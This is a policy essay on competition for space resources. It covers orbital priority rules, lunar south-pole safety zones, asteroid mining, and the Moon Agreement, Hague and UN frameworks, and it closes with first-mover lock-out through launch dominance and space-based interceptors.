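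The politics of orbital computing could matter sooner than its economics. SpaceX owns most of the world's working satellites and, since it acquired xAI, a leading AI developer. It also owns the only rocket likely to make orbital computing cheap in the near future. If computing did move to orbit, rival AI developers might have to buy launches from SpaceX.

### Priority by date and the risk of hoarding

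Priority by date has prevented much conflict over radio frequencies. When two satellites transmit on the same frequency to the same area, both services suffer, so both operators want a rule about who gives way. Companies also need permission from every country where they sell a service, so a company that ignored the ITU could lose its customers. These incentives help explain why most operators comply even though the ITU can't punish anyone.

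International rules on orbits and radio frequencies don't always prevent disputes. Around 1990 Tonga, which had no satellites, filed for 16 geostationary positions. After protests it kept six and leased them to foreign companies. In 1997, during a dispute over one of these positions, an Indonesian operator jammed a satellite that was using it.

Both incentives would be weaker in a contest for sunlight. If one actor's collectors orbit closer to the Sun than another's, only the outer collectors lose light, so the owner of the inner ones has little reason to give way. And an owner that used the power for its own computers and factories would not need customers in other countries.

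Regulators have long known that giving priority to earlier filings encourages hoarding. The FCC usually considers competing applications for the same frequencies together, in a "processing round", because granting licences in order of arrival could shut out later companies. According to The Space Review's essay, a recent rule also lets new constellations reduce the service of older ones by up to 3%. The FCC used to require most companies to put up a bond of $1 million, rising to $5 million, which they would lose if they didn't build. For a constellation of a million satellites, a $5 million bond comes to $5 per satellite. In July 2026 the FCC abolished the bond for low-orbit systems licensed outside a processing round, according to the National Law Review's *FCC Space Modernization Series (Part 1)* (2026).

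SpaceX used the same reasoning to ask for exemptions for its data centres. In *Waiver Requests*, it argued that it could not be hoarding because it claimed no priority and would not interfere with anyone's signals. That is a good argument about frequencies, but it doesn't address the orbital space that a million satellites would take up. A company that communicates by laser could fill the best dawn-dusk orbits without priority from the ITU, and later companies would have to fit in around its satellites.

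Launching satellites is therefore a more serious form of hoarding than filing paper claims. Rwanda's huge filing has not stopped SpaceX from launching thousands of Starlinks. A constellation in orbit is harder to get around, although its owner has to keep replacing the satellites. The ITU's deadlines work against countries that file and don't build, but they would do little to restrain self-replicating industry. An actor that started with ten satellites and doubled their number every eight months would have about 116,000 after nine years and a million after eleven. If similar deadlines applied around the Sun, such an actor would meet all of them and keep everything it had asked for.

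## Lunar sites and asteroids

The United States and China both want to build on the same few square kilometres near the Moon's south pole, even though the Moon's surface is larger than Africa. No agency like the ITU allocates lunar sites, so a country gets one by landing there. Asteroids far outnumber good lunar sites, but few of the asteroids within easy reach are likely to be worth mining.

### Sunlight and ice at the south pole

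Over most of the Moon, night lasts about two weeks, and equipment needs large batteries or a reactor to survive it. At the pole, the Sun circles the horizon once a month and never rises more than about 1.5 degrees above it. High ridges there are sunlit nearly all the time. The floors of some deep craters have been dark for billions of years, and temperatures in them can fall to −203 degrees Celsius, according to NASA figures in The Business Times' *China hunts for lunar ice in one of solar system's coldest places*.

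Height maps from NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter show that no spot near the south pole has permanent sunlight. The sunniest points lie on the rim of Shackleton, a crater 21 kilometres wide, and on the ridge that connects it to the neighbouring crater de Gerlache. They get sunlight for roughly 80 to 90% of the year at ground level, and a few percent more at the top of a ten-metre mast. Darkness there lasts days at a time, rather than the two weeks of a typical lunar night.

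Elvis and colleagues estimate that the Moon's almost permanently sunlit peaks cover about one square kilometre in total. In 2020 the same researchers surveyed other valuable places, such as the coldest craters and the smooth plains on the far side that suit radio telescopes. They typically found fewer than ten key sites of each type, each a few kilometres across. More sites are usable if a base can tolerate more darkness. In 2024 NASA listed nine candidate regions for its first crewed landing, spread widely around the pole.

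Neighbours on a ridge could also shade each other's solar panels. Because the Sun is so low, the panels have to stand upright, and on level ground a panel ten metres tall casts a shadow at least 380 metres long. A row of such panels 100 metres wide would block a neighbour's sunlight at that distance for more than a day each month.

The ice is much less certain than the sunlight. The Space Review's *Strategic celestography and lunar competition* treats its presence in the dark craters as confirmed, which is fair for at least one crater, Cabeus, about 150 kilometres from the pole. NASA crashed a rocket stage into it in 2009 and estimated from the debris that the soil was 5.6% water by mass, give or take 2.9 percentage points. But infrared measurements published in 2018 found signs of surface ice in only about 3.5% of the ground cold enough to preserve it.

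These measurements allow a wide range of totals. The south polar region has about 16,000 square kilometres of permanently shadowed ground. If the top metre of all this ground had the same concentration of water as Cabeus, it would hold about 1.3 billion tonnes. If only 3.5% of the ground did, the total would be nearly 50 million tonnes. Even the lower figure would supply a base for a very long time, so the scarce resource is ice close to a well-lit ridge.

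NASA hopes to learn more from PROMISE, a nuclear-powered rover it aims to launch in late 2028. During an 18-month mission, the rover will drill about a metre into the ground near the pole. Until rovers like this send back data, governments will be choosing sites without knowing which craters have minable ice.

### The American and Chinese programmes

The American-led Artemis programme sent a crew around the Moon in April 2026, the first human mission there since Apollo, according to the Belfer Center's *The New Space Race*. A few weeks earlier, NASA administrator Jared Isaacman had announced a $20 billion plan for a permanent outpost. NASA intends to test its new landers in Earth orbit in 2027 and land a crew in 2028, according to Deal (2026), *NASA Shares Plans to Accelerate Artemis, Return to Moon*.

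China and Russia lead a separate project, the International Lunar Research Station, and China is doing most of the visible work. On 23 August 2026, China called off the imminent launch of Chang'e-7, a robotic mission with an orbiter, a lander, a rover and a probe that hops into dark craters. Its space agency said only that the mission did not meet launch conditions and could not fly in this year's window, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Abruptly Postpones Ambitious Chang’e-7 Lunar Mission Launch* (2026). Clubic's *La Chine annonce un atterrissage habité sur la Lune avant 2030* attributes the postponement to a tropical storm and gives the most detailed Chinese timetable so far.

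| Year | Artemis | China and Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Blue Origin cargo lander to the Shackleton area; Artemis III tests landers in Earth orbit | Chang'e-7 to the south pole; first uncrewed test of the Mengzhou crew capsule |
| 2028 | Artemis IV lands a crew; PROMISE launches late in the year | Test of the Lanyue crew lander |
| 2029 | Start of permanent infrastructure | Chang'e-8; uncrewed rehearsal in lunar orbit; crewed landing before 2030 |
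| 2030s | Permanent habitation, from 2032 or later | Joint station by 2035 |

Neither timetable has much slack. Clubic's *Course à la Lune* reports that Isaacman admitted in an internal September memo that Artemis III was about 90 days late. The landers also depend on two rockets, one grounded in November and the other not yet operational. China has to fit its full rehearsal and its first crewed landing into the same year. As of late November, it had not yet flown the full Long March 10 rocket, according to Global Times' *China to conduct key tests for crewed moon landing*.

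The amounts of equipment are small. FOX 35 Orlando's *Life on the moon?* describes NASA's three phases, which together involve 71 landings and 214 tonnes of cargo. An industry that began with all of that cargo would need about 12 doublings to reach the million tonnes where the earlier growth example started.

Who reaches the best lunar sites first may depend on robotic missions. Blue Origin's cargo lander is going to the ridge beside Shackleton crater, and the crater's rim is a candidate site for China's Chang'e-7. Isaacman said in September that the United States may have "dodged a bullet" when China postponed the mission, because Chang'e-7 could have denied NASA access to some of the most interesting places.

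This seems exaggerated for a single robotic mission. Even if China had asked everyone to stay two kilometres from its lander, the restriction would have covered only about 4 of the 66 kilometres of Shackleton's rim, though it could have included the best-lit point. A rover and a hopper would have spread the activity further, but China would have had no operation left to protect once the robots stopped working.

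### How a safety zone could keep others out

In August 2025, Sean Duffy, then NASA's acting administrator, said of a part of the Moon with both ice and sunlight, "We want to get there first and claim that for America." He was speaking about plans to put a 100-kilowatt nuclear reactor on the Moon by 2030. In his directive on the reactor, he warned that the first country to deploy one could declare a "keep-out zone". Nelson and Schuman observe that the directive did not itself adopt a policy of claiming territory, but they worry that such language from a senior official will encourage other countries to think the same way.

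A country could keep others out without claiming anything. The Artemis Accords provide for safety zones, areas around a space operation within which others are asked to notify and coordinate, to avoid interference. Suppose a country puts a reactor on the ridge beside Shackleton and builds a base around it. The exclusion could then develop in steps:

1. The reactor emits radiation. Designers who want to save weight on shielding often plan to keep people about a kilometre away, so the country announces a zone of that radius, which covers 3.1 square kilometres.
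2. Supply ships land nearby. Their exhaust throws dust and stones a long way because there is no air to slow them. NASA's guidelines for protecting the Apollo sites ask new landers to keep two kilometres away, and a zone of that radius covers 12.6 square kilometres.
3. The base runs cables along the ridge and sends rovers into a crater for ice. Each activity gets its own zone.
4. The reactor wears out after ten years or so, and the country replaces it. The zones stay.

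Every zone in this example has a sound engineering reason. Other countries could still send a rover through after giving notice, but they could not safely land, dig or put up tall panels on the best part of the ridge. Michelle Hanlon, a space law professor quoted by Nelson and Schuman, says the first country to arrive in effect draws "a line on the lunar map".

Section 11 of the Accords sets limits on these zones. A zone's size should suit the operation and rest on accepted scientific and engineering principles. The zone should change as the operation changes and end when the operation stops. Signatories should promptly notify each other and the UN Secretary-General of the zone, explain its basis to any signatory that asks, and respect everyone's free access to all areas of the Moon.

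*The Moon as a Test Case for Coercion Theory* (Berkenstock and Manuel, 2026) calls the zones undefined. The Accords state what a zone is for, but they set no maximum size or duration and name nobody to settle disputes. Burying the reactor or building a proper landing pad would shrink the zones, but the Accords leave the owner to decide how much to spend on such measures before asking others to stay away.

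American officials now worry that China will declare exclusion zones around its own landers, according to Qubit's *A NASA vezetője szerint Kína kizárhatta volna az USA-t a Hold legértékesebb* (2026). China has not signed the Artemis Accords, so it is not bound by their limits on such zones or by any promise to respect American ones. Both countries would still owe each other due regard under the Outer Space Treaty, but they have few ways to work out what that means in practice because Congress has restricted NASA's direct cooperation with China since 2011.

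Berkenstock and Manuel conclude that the first country with a lasting presence will have outsized power over the rules and might block rivals from critical areas. They want the United States to speed up its missions, agree on definitions with its allies and announce what behaviour it will not tolerate. Agreed definitions would help no matter who arrived first, but faster missions might not. A country that rushed to occupy the ridge would give China a reason to do the same elsewhere, and both would have less time to agree on the size of zones.

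### Asteroids

Near-Earth asteroids, whose orbits bring them close to Earth's, are the easiest to mine, and astronomers have found more than 40,000 of them. Some take less fuel to reach than the Moon's surface, because their gravity is so weak that landing takes almost none. The difficulty is timing, because the closer an asteroid's orbital period is to one year, the longer it goes between passes near Earth. An asteroid that orbits the Sun in 13 months passes near Earth only once every 13 years.

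A rival that missed an asteroid's close pass by Earth would have to make a much harder journey or wait for the next pass. A ten-tonne plant that doubled in mass every eight months could double 19 times in 13 years, enough to consume a metallic asteroid 100 metres wide. A short delay on Earth could therefore leave the rival with none of that asteroid, though it would have others to choose from.

Near-Earth asteroids worth mining for platinum-group metals may be rare. In 2014 the astronomer Martin Elvis estimated that about 1% of near-Earth asteroids are rich in these metals. He then counted only those large enough to be worth a billion dollars that a spacecraft could reach from low Earth orbit with a speed change of under 4.5 kilometres per second. About ten remained out of some 20,000. Elvis stressed that this figure was uncertain, and calculated that raising the limit to 5.7 kilometres per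 second would increase it tenfold. The scarcity therefore depends on the cost of transport, which self-replicating industry would reduce. He also expected about 18 asteroids of that size to have water worth mining, along with thousands of smaller ones that would be hard to find.

Nobody has mined an asteroid commercially. AstroForge, a Californian startup that wants to mine platinum-group metals, launched a small test refinery into Earth orbit in April 2023 but could not get it to work. In February 2025 it launched Odin, a probe meant to fly past a small asteroid that the company hoped was metallic, and lost contact soon afterwards. It then planned a third spacecraft, Vestri, to land on an asteroid. Another American startup, Karman+, has planned a 2027 mission to dig up asteroid soil. Two earlier firms, Planetary Resources and Deep Space Industries, ran short of money, and other companies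 had bought both by early 2019.

A metallic asteroid 100 metres wide with 50 parts per million of platinum-group metals would contain about 130 tonnes of them, nearly a third of the world's annual mine production. A company that brought all of it to Earth at once would push the price below what it had counted on.

### Whether the Moon is worth competing for

Bleddyn Bowen, a scholar of space warfare, raises the same objection to mining the Moon in *High Ground or High Fantasy* (Goswami, Bowen and Wilson, 2024), a debate with the space policy analyst Namrata Goswami. Bowen thinks nobody knows enough about the Moon's deposits to say which would be profitable, and he compares the present enthusiasm to twentieth-century hopes for minerals from the seabed and Antarctica. He also points out that governments are paying for the supposed lunar economy. NASA's recent contracts support this point, since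 the agency has just chosen eight companies to compete for up to $10 billion of its own lunar deliveries.

Bowen sees even less military value in the Moon. Satellites in Earth orbit guide weapons and relay orders, but the Moon is about 400,000 kilometres away and is useful for neither. An attack launched from there would take days to arrive, and a laser beam would lose most of its strength on the way. He suggests that China would be wasting any weapons it put around the Moon, because they could do little harm there.

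Goswami replies that the Moon has water for making rocket fuel and air, and aluminium, iron and silicon for building large structures. She expects China to build an industry there, and argues that the first countries to arrive tend to set the rules. She says preparing would cost little, since most proposals would add about 200 people to the US Space Force over five years and take less than 1% of its annual budget.

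She also describes a way to use the Moon against satellites near Earth. Researchers at a Chinese satellite control centre have studied swinging a satellite around the Moon and into geostationary orbit in the opposite direction to all the others. It would pass every geostationary satellite within 12 hours, at about six kilometres per second, which leaves little time for inspection and would make a collision devastating. Bowen's point about long travel times doesn't answer this threat, because the satellite could wait in its new orbit for years before anyone used it. But the threat would be in Earth orbit, where Bowen already wants the Space Force to concentrate.

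For AI-empowered actors, the most important disagreement is over whether those who fall behind can catch up. Bowen is confident that if the Moon proved valuable, the United States and its allies could respond with resources that nobody else could match, as America did after falling behind in early rocketry. This is convincing as long as lunar bases grow only as fast as governments send cargo. The argument would fail against self-replicating industry if the allies waited too long, because the effort needed to catch up would double each time the leader's machines did. Such an industry would not depend on metal prices on Earth either, since it would use the metal itself. Still, Bowen is right that nobody has shown that lunar industry works, and building it will take more than landing first.

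### What would still be scarce for self-replicating industry

The sunlit peaks would quickly lose their importance as industry outgrew the power they could supply. If they formed one square kilometre of level ground, panels ten metres tall would catch about 14 megawatts of light there and deliver perhaps 4 megawatts of electricity, as much as 40 of Duffy's reactors. The real peaks could supply several times more, because they are scattered and their panels would shade each other less. An industry that started with one of Duffy's reactors and doubled its power every eight months would pass 4 megawatts after three and a half years.

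Ordinary lunar ground would be more useful with machines that can copy themselves. The Moon intercepts 1.3 × 10¹⁶ watts of sunlight, about 650 times human energy use, and common lunar rock contains plenty of oxygen, silicon, iron and aluminium. A belt of solar panels around the pole at 85 degrees south would be about 950 kilometres long, and roughly half of it would be in sunlight at any time, except where hills cast shadows. Building it would be a modest project for such machines, though an enormous one for a few astronauts.

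Ice would stay scarce for longer. If water made up 1% of the mass of an industry that began with a million tonnes of machines, the industry would need all 1.3 billion tonnes of the higher estimate after 17 doublings, or about 11 years at eight months each. On the lower estimate, the ice would run out after about eight years. The industry would then need to bring water from asteroids, which have plenty. Ceres alone probably contains more than 100 million times as much water as the higher estimate for the lunar south pole.

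The Moon's polar sites would matter mainly if losing them delayed a rival's start. But a rival could avoid much of that delay by bringing a reactor and building elsewhere on the Moon, or by starting on a water-rich asteroid. Once industry had spread beyond the Moon, the scarcest places would be the orbits closest to the Sun, where no rival could block the sunlight.

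## International regimes for sharing space resources

Governments have written one treaty on sharing the Moon's minerals, and no country that has landed a spacecraft there is a party to it. A private group that met in The Hague later drafted a milder framework. A UN working group is trying to agree by 2027 on principles that would probably not be legally binding.

### The Moon Agreement

The Soviet Union asked the UN for a treaty on the Moon in May 1971, according to a law review article by Dula. Eight years of negotiation produced the UN General Assembly's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979), which also covers every other celestial body in the solar system except Earth.

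Article 11 of the Moon Agreement declares the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind. No state, company or person can own the surface, the subsurface or "natural resources in place", and building a base gives no title to the ground beneath it. The parties agree to set up an international regime to govern exploitation of the resources "as such exploitation is about to become feasible". One of the regime's purposes is "equitable sharing" of the benefits among the parties, with special consideration for developing countries and for those that helped to explore the Moon.

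The Agreement calls for equitable sharing, which does not mean equal sharing, and it contains no formula or royalty rate. States could claim to comply whether the regime gave poor countries a fifth of the profits or a fiftieth. The Agreement leaves nearly every hard question to the later regime.

The Moon Agreement assigns no one to decide when exploitation is about to become feasible. Under Article 18, a third of the parties can ask the UN Secretary-General to call a review conference, which goes ahead if a majority agrees. The conference would have to consider the regime for governing exploitation, but amendments bind only the parties that accept them.

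Lawyers disagree about whether a party may mine before the regime exists. The words "in place" suggest that miners can own ore once they dig it up, and the text doesn't expressly forbid digging. American negotiators read it that way. But Article 11 also requires all resource activities to be compatible with the regime's purposes, which include equitable sharing. The only uses the Agreement expressly permits are scientific samples and supplies for scientific missions. A mine might comply if it shared some of its proceeds, but it would be hard to defend if it kept everything.

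The Agreement's literal wording might even apply to a Dyson swarm, since the Sun is a celestial body in the solar system and the text also covers orbits around such bodies. But the drafters were surely thinking of moons, planets and asteroids, and any government that wanted to build a swarm would point this out.

### Why the space powers stayed out

American diplomats had helped write the Agreement, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote. Much of the opposition in the United States came from the L5 Society, a group of a few thousand space colony enthusiasts. It hired Leigh Ratiner, a Washington lawyer who had worked on the law of the sea negotiations, to lobby against the Agreement.

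Campaigners against the Moon Agreement argued that no company would risk billions of dollars on a mine if an international body could set the terms afterwards. They pointed to the regime that governments were then negotiating for the deep seabed, under which an international authority would have its own mining company and private firms would have to sell that company their technology. Senators Frank Church and Jacob Javits, the leading Democrat and Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, wrote to the Secretary of State to object to the Moon Agreement, and the United States never signed it.

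The Soviet Union resisted the common heritage clause for most of the 1970s, accepted it only at the end, and did not sign the agreement either. The International Trade Centre's *Agreement governing the Activities of States on the Moon* attributes both countries' refusal mainly to that clause. China joined the UN's space committee only in 1980, after the other members had finished the text.

The space lawyers Jakhu, Hobe and Freeland (2010) argued that most of the criticism of the Agreement was unjustified and that investors needed agreed rules. They are right that the Agreement itself contains little that should worry a mining company, since it requires neither an international mining company nor the transfer of technology. But the campaigners worried about what a later conference might add, and the text did little to limit those additions.

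Later events at sea gave them some support. Most rich countries stayed out of the seabed regime until 1994, when a new agreement dropped the compulsory transfer of technology. The International Seabed Authority began work that year and still had no rules for commercial mining thirty years later. In 2021 the Pacific island state of Nauru invoked a clause that gave the Authority two years to finish the rules, but the Authority missed the deadline.

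The Moon Agreement took effect in July 1984, after Austria became the fifth country to ratify it. *The Moon Agreement Forty Years Later* (Mayer, 2022) counts eighteen parties as of January 2018, none of which launched its own astronauts or planned to. France and India have signed it but not ratified it.

Saudi Arabia gave notice in January 2023 that it would withdraw from the Moon Agreement, and it left a year later. That left seventeen parties: Armenia, Australia, Austria, Belgium, Chile, Kazakhstan, Kuwait, Lebanon, Mexico, Morocco, the Netherlands, Pakistan, Peru, the Philippines, Turkey, Uruguay and Venezuela. Saudi Arabia had signed the American-led Artemis Accords six months before giving notice, and the two decisions were probably connected. But at least nine of the remaining parties have also signed the Accords, so most of them evidently think a country can belong to both.

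### The Hague Building Blocks

In November 2019, the Hague Space Resources Governance Working Group, which included officials, companies, academics and campaigners, adopted twenty "Building Blocks" for a future international framework. These would secure miners' rights but leave most sharing of benefits voluntary, whereas the Moon Agreement had promised sharing and left the right to mine unclear.

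Its main device is the priority right, which would work roughly as follows:

1. A mining company gets authorisation from its government.
2. An international registry records the planned operation.
3. The company gains a priority right to search for and recover resources in that place, and other countries recognise it. The right covers a maximum area and lasts for a maximum time.
4. The company owns whatever it recovers under national law or an international agreement, and other countries recognise that too.

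A priority right is more like an exploration licence on Earth than like ownership. The Building Blocks do not specify the right's area or duration, because the group wanted both to depend on the operation. Governments could also set up safety zones around their companies' work, as under the Artemis Accords.

The group rejected compulsory payments as a way to share benefits. Countries would instead share them through training, access to data, joint ventures and exchanges of technology on terms that both sides accept, and perhaps through an international fund. This largely answers the L5 Society's objection, since a company would know in advance that nobody could tax its mine for the benefit of other countries. But it would entitle poor countries to very little.

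The registry would also reward early filing. Time limits would stop a company from holding one site forever, but the Building Blocks do not limit how many sites it may register. Without fees or deadlines for starting work, companies would have reason to claim more sites than they can use, just as they have with radio frequencies at the ITU.

### The UN working group

In 2021 the UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) set up a working group on space resources under its legal subcommittee. According to UNOOSA's web page *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, the group's mandate is to collect information, study existing law, assess whether more rules would help and draft "initial recommended principles", which the General Assembly might then adopt. The mandate lists benefit sharing, which is central to the 1979 Moon Agreement, only among the subjects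 for possible further work.

The committee makes every decision by consensus, so any of its 110 members can block a text. In 2024 the subcommittee could not agree on a substantive report of its session (UNOOSA, 2024). In March 2025 the working group nevertheless obtained a first draft of the principles, COPUOS's *Initial draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (2025). Steven Freeland, the lawyer who defended the Moon Agreement in 2010 and now chairs the group, wrote the draft.

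The first of the draft's two parts contains points on which members seemed broadly to agree. Much of it restates the Outer Space Treaty, though it makes explicit that governments owe due regard to countries that cannot mine yet but may want to later.

The second part lists what members had not agreed on, and most of what would matter in a contest for resources is there:

- **Ownership.** One clause copies the position of the Artemis Accords that extraction does not inherently constitute national appropriation. It still lacked agreement in the October 2025 draft, according to Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025).
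- **Safety zones.** Members disagree about whether a country may create one and about what notice it must give. The draft leaves rules on size and duration for later.
- **Using things up.** A possible clause would tell countries to avoid depleting the resources of a site or destroying a celestial body.
- **Benefits and oversight.** Rules for sharing benefits, an international licensing system and a way to settle disputes all appear as things that a future revision might include.

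Some of the agreed text became less settled during negotiation. In the March draft, states "shall" be guided by the principles. The July version, *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (Freeland and Ahmed), puts both "shall" and "should" in brackets, which usually mark disputed wording. It also adds a bracketed sentence saying that the principles create no legally binding rights or obligations. One member wanted countries to consider a special international body to ensure compliance. Another proposal would make the principles voluntary and emphasise predictability for investors.

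Part of the disagreement is the older dispute over whether national mining laws break the Outer Space Treaty. Governments were still arguing about this at the full committee's 2025 session, according to the National Space Society's *NSS COPUOS 2025 REPORT* (2025). A government that thinks its companies already have the right to mine has little reason to accept conditions on that right, and it can keep the current situation by refusing to agree to anything new.

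### What the 2026 sessions decided

A UN funding shortage made negotiation harder. The legal subcommittee held 20 meetings in 2025, but UNOOSA's *Legal Subcommittee* (2026) lists only 12 for the April 2026 session and shows that most statements were limited to three minutes. The working group also met informally before, during and after the session.

On 21 April Freeland reported only procedural results. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, the group agreed to go through the preamble, definitions and principles in order. Freeland and his vice-chair would prepare a consolidated draft by early September. The group would then hold up to six more meetings before the next session, aiming to reach consensus by 2027. *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026) describes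 the 24 September meeting as the first of the six. If each meeting lasts 90 minutes, as some did in 2025, six will provide nine hours of negotiation.

The full committee did worse in June, when it failed to adopt a report or agree on an agenda or schedule for 2027, the year the principles are due. Martinez (2026), in *COPUOS at a turning point*, writes that Italy, as chair, was to seek agreement on the agenda and schedule at the General Assembly in October. One dispute was over the term "developing countries". The United States had rejected it in February in favour of "countries in special situations", while China and several others wanted to keep it. A benefit-sharing scheme has to specify who receives the benefits, so this dispute suggests that agreement on the scheme itself will be difficult.

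In a position paper reported by the Egyptian news site El Balad, China has called for shared benefits and for the UN to be the main channel of space governance. China has little to lose from this position while the United States has the cheapest rockets. Its commitment would be clearer if it took the lead in lunar mining and had more to lose by sharing.

### How the three compare

| | Moon Agreement | Hague Building Blocks | UN draft principles |
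|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binds 17 states | None; a private group's proposal | Probably none, even if adopted |
| Who may extract | Unclear until a regime exists | Authorised companies with a priority right | States and the companies they authorise, if extraction is lawful at all |
| Who is paid | All parties, "equitably" | Nobody has to be | Left for later |
| Who decides disputes | The states involved; any party can seek the Secretary-General's help | The parties, or arbitrators they accept | The states involved, through consultation |
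| How a cheat is punished | No penalty | No fixed penalty; others might stop recognising its rights | No penalty; one member wants a compliance body |

The Moon Agreement has the strongest rules on inspection. Article 15 opens every base and machine on the Moon to other parties after reasonable notice. Any party that suspects a breach can demand consultations, and any other party can join them. If the talks fail, the parties must settle the dispute by "other peaceful means of their choice", so a party can refuse to go to court.

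### Industry that doubles every year

All three texts depend on meetings, reports and notices. The next table shows how much an industry that doubled every year would grow in the time various diplomatic procedures take.

| Procedure | Time | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Interval between early mission reports under the Moon Agreement | 30 days | 6% |
| Interval between sessions of the legal subcommittee | 1 year | 2 times |
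| Notice to leave the Moon Agreement | 1 year | 2 times |
| UN working group, from creation to deadline | 6 years | 64 times |
| Moon Agreement, from the Soviet request to entry into force | 13 years | About 8,000 times |
| Law of the sea treaty, from the first conference session to entry into force | 21 years | About 2 million times |

Rules that apply without any further decision would work best for an industry that doubles every year. The Moon Agreement's ban on owning resources in place applies however many machines a party operates. Its inspection rule would also still work, because the industry would grow only 6% during a month's notice. Parties must report every thirty days at first. After six months they need to report only "significant additions", but a doubling within a year would certainly count as one. The limit on the size of bases is weaker, because it allows a party the area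 its station needs, and a station that copies itself always needs more.

The duty to create a regime assumes that governments will foresee mining long before it matters. That was reasonable in 1979, when a lunar mine would have taken decades of launches from Earth. But until the first self-copying factory works, a reluctant government can say that exploitation is not about to become feasible. Once the factory works, negotiation may be too slow. If the parties opened talks then and took 13 years, a 1,000-tonne factory that doubled in mass every year would have become an industry of about 8 million tonnes.

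Priority rights would work better than a treaty conference if the registry could act quickly. Suppose a company receives 100 square kilometres of the Moon, begins by mining one, and doubles the mined area every year. It would fill the site in less than seven years. It would then need one more site of the same size in the first year after that, two in the second and more than 500 in the tenth. A registry with the power to refuse new sites could therefore stop most of the growth. The Building Blocks do not clearly authorise the registry to refuse a company merely because it already has a large area.

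The UN draft's disputed clause on destroying celestial bodies would restrict a fast-growing industry more directly than anything in the agreed part, without anyone having to calculate shares. It would apply to a small asteroid as well as to Mercury. Under the agreed part, miners should restore the sites they have used "to the greatest extent practicable", but a company that had turned an entire asteroid into machines could say that no restoration was practicable. A bracketed phrase in the definition would exclude solar energy. If that phrase stayed, the principles would apply to the mines that supplied a swarm but not to the swarm's use of sunlight.

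Benefit sharing also has a timing problem. An industry that turns all its output into more machines sells nothing, so a royalty on sales would bring in no money until growth slowed. By then the owner might be too powerful to force to pay. The training and technology on the Hague group's list could be worth much more than money if they came early. Under the earlier head-start formula, with a doubling time of one year, a country that received a working factory the size of the leader's first one a year after the leader started would end up with a third of what the two built. If the factory came five years after the leader started, the country's share would be 3%.

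Enforcement would probably have to come from national governments and from trade. A government that authorises a company can put a size limit in the licence and check compliance every month, without waiting for UN negotiations in Vienna. Other countries could also refuse to recognise the title to metal held by a company that breaks the limit, though that would hurt the company only if it wanted to sell the metal.

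## Whether a leader could keep rivals out and defend what it holds

If neither a treaty nor its own government restrained a leader in space, the leader might try to stop rivals from following. Forethought's *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (2026), by Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse, calls this lock-out. Soft lock-out means occupying scarce places first, so that latecomers have to pay more to get started, while hard lock-out means using force to keep them from reaching space at all. Both rely on rivals having to launch their first machines from Earth on rockets.

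### Occupying the best places

Stone and colleagues estimate that a leader could plausibly make a comparable presence in space $49–73 billion more expensive for a rival. It would do this through two soft strategies, filling the most useful orbits around Earth with data centres and claiming the best sites on the Moon. This would add 5–7% to a project of about $1 trillion, which they consider small given the stakes.

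For a rival that wanted to match the leader's size, starting a month late would also be a bigger setback than losing all of these places, because an industry that doubles every eight months grows by 5–7% in about three weeks.

Launch capacity could matter much more. In *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026), a Forethought podcast episode, Parrack and Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying. If every country sent up self-copying machinery in proportion to its launch capacity, and all of it grew equally fast, the United States would have 99 times as much as everyone else combined. If the machinery doubled every eight months, that would equal a head start of about four and a half years. The United States could gain this advantage without obstructing anyone. Rivals could reduce it by building better rockets,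 unless the United States used force to stop them.

### Shooting down rockets

Hard lock-out would most likely use space-based interceptors, which are small weapons in orbit that could destroy a rocket as it climbs. Stone and colleagues estimate that a system covering only today's fixed launch sites would cost a leader $150–390 billion to set up and $0.6–1.6 trillion over 20 years. The 20-year cost is about four times the initial one, roughly what the leader would pay to rebuild the constellation every five years.

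The United States is already working on something similar. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a missile defence system now called Golden Dome. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), the order requires interceptors in space that can hit missiles in the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight when the engines are still firing. General Chance Saltzman, the head of the US Space Force, said in an interview covered by TWZ's *Putting Missile Interceptors In Space Critical To Defending U.S. Citizens* (2025) that he wanted the interceptors to work as far from American territory as possible.

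The military blog Naval Gazing (2025) explains why American planners have returned so often to the idea of interceptors in orbit. A missile under power is much more vulnerable than a warhead, and one interceptor can destroy it before it releases several warheads. But the defender has very little time, and an interceptor launched from the ground is usually too far away to reach the missile. Project BAMBI, from the early 1960s, would have used 500 satellites with large mesh nets. FPRI considers Golden Dome more or less the same as Brilliant Pebbles, a plan from President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. The United States never deployed BAMBI or Brilliant Pebbles.

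One difficulty with orbital interceptors is that a satellite in low orbit can't stay above a launch site, so most of them are always out of range. An interceptor that could reach anything within 800 kilometres in the time available would cover about 0.4% of Earth's surface, so the owner would need around 250 in orbit to have one in position on average. Stopping ten missiles launched together from the same area would take about 2,500, even if none missed.

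The consultancy AlixPartners reports cost estimates for Golden Dome that range from $185 billion to $3.6 trillion, depending on the system's capabilities, and says Congress has provided about $37 billion so far. Arena Magazine's *Trashing Out* argues that the attacker has the economic advantage, because it can build enough missiles to use up the interceptors and still have more to launch. The programme's head, General Michael Guetlein, nevertheless expects it to be operational by mid-2028.

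In Defense One's *Space-based interceptors make even less sense now* (2026), two MIT researchers criticise a newer proposal to also use the interceptors against missiles in midcourse, when the missiles are coasting through space. The main reason for putting interceptors in orbit was to hit missiles before they could release decoys, which they can do by midcourse. The researchers expect the change to raise the cost and defeat that purpose.

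In some ways, blocking access to space would be easier than stopping a nuclear attack. A rocket bound for orbit usually fires its engines for eight or nine minutes, compared with three to five for a long-range missile, which leaves more time to intercept it while they burn. Letting an ordinary satellite through would also do the leader very little harm, whereas a single warhead that gets past a missile defence may destroy a city.

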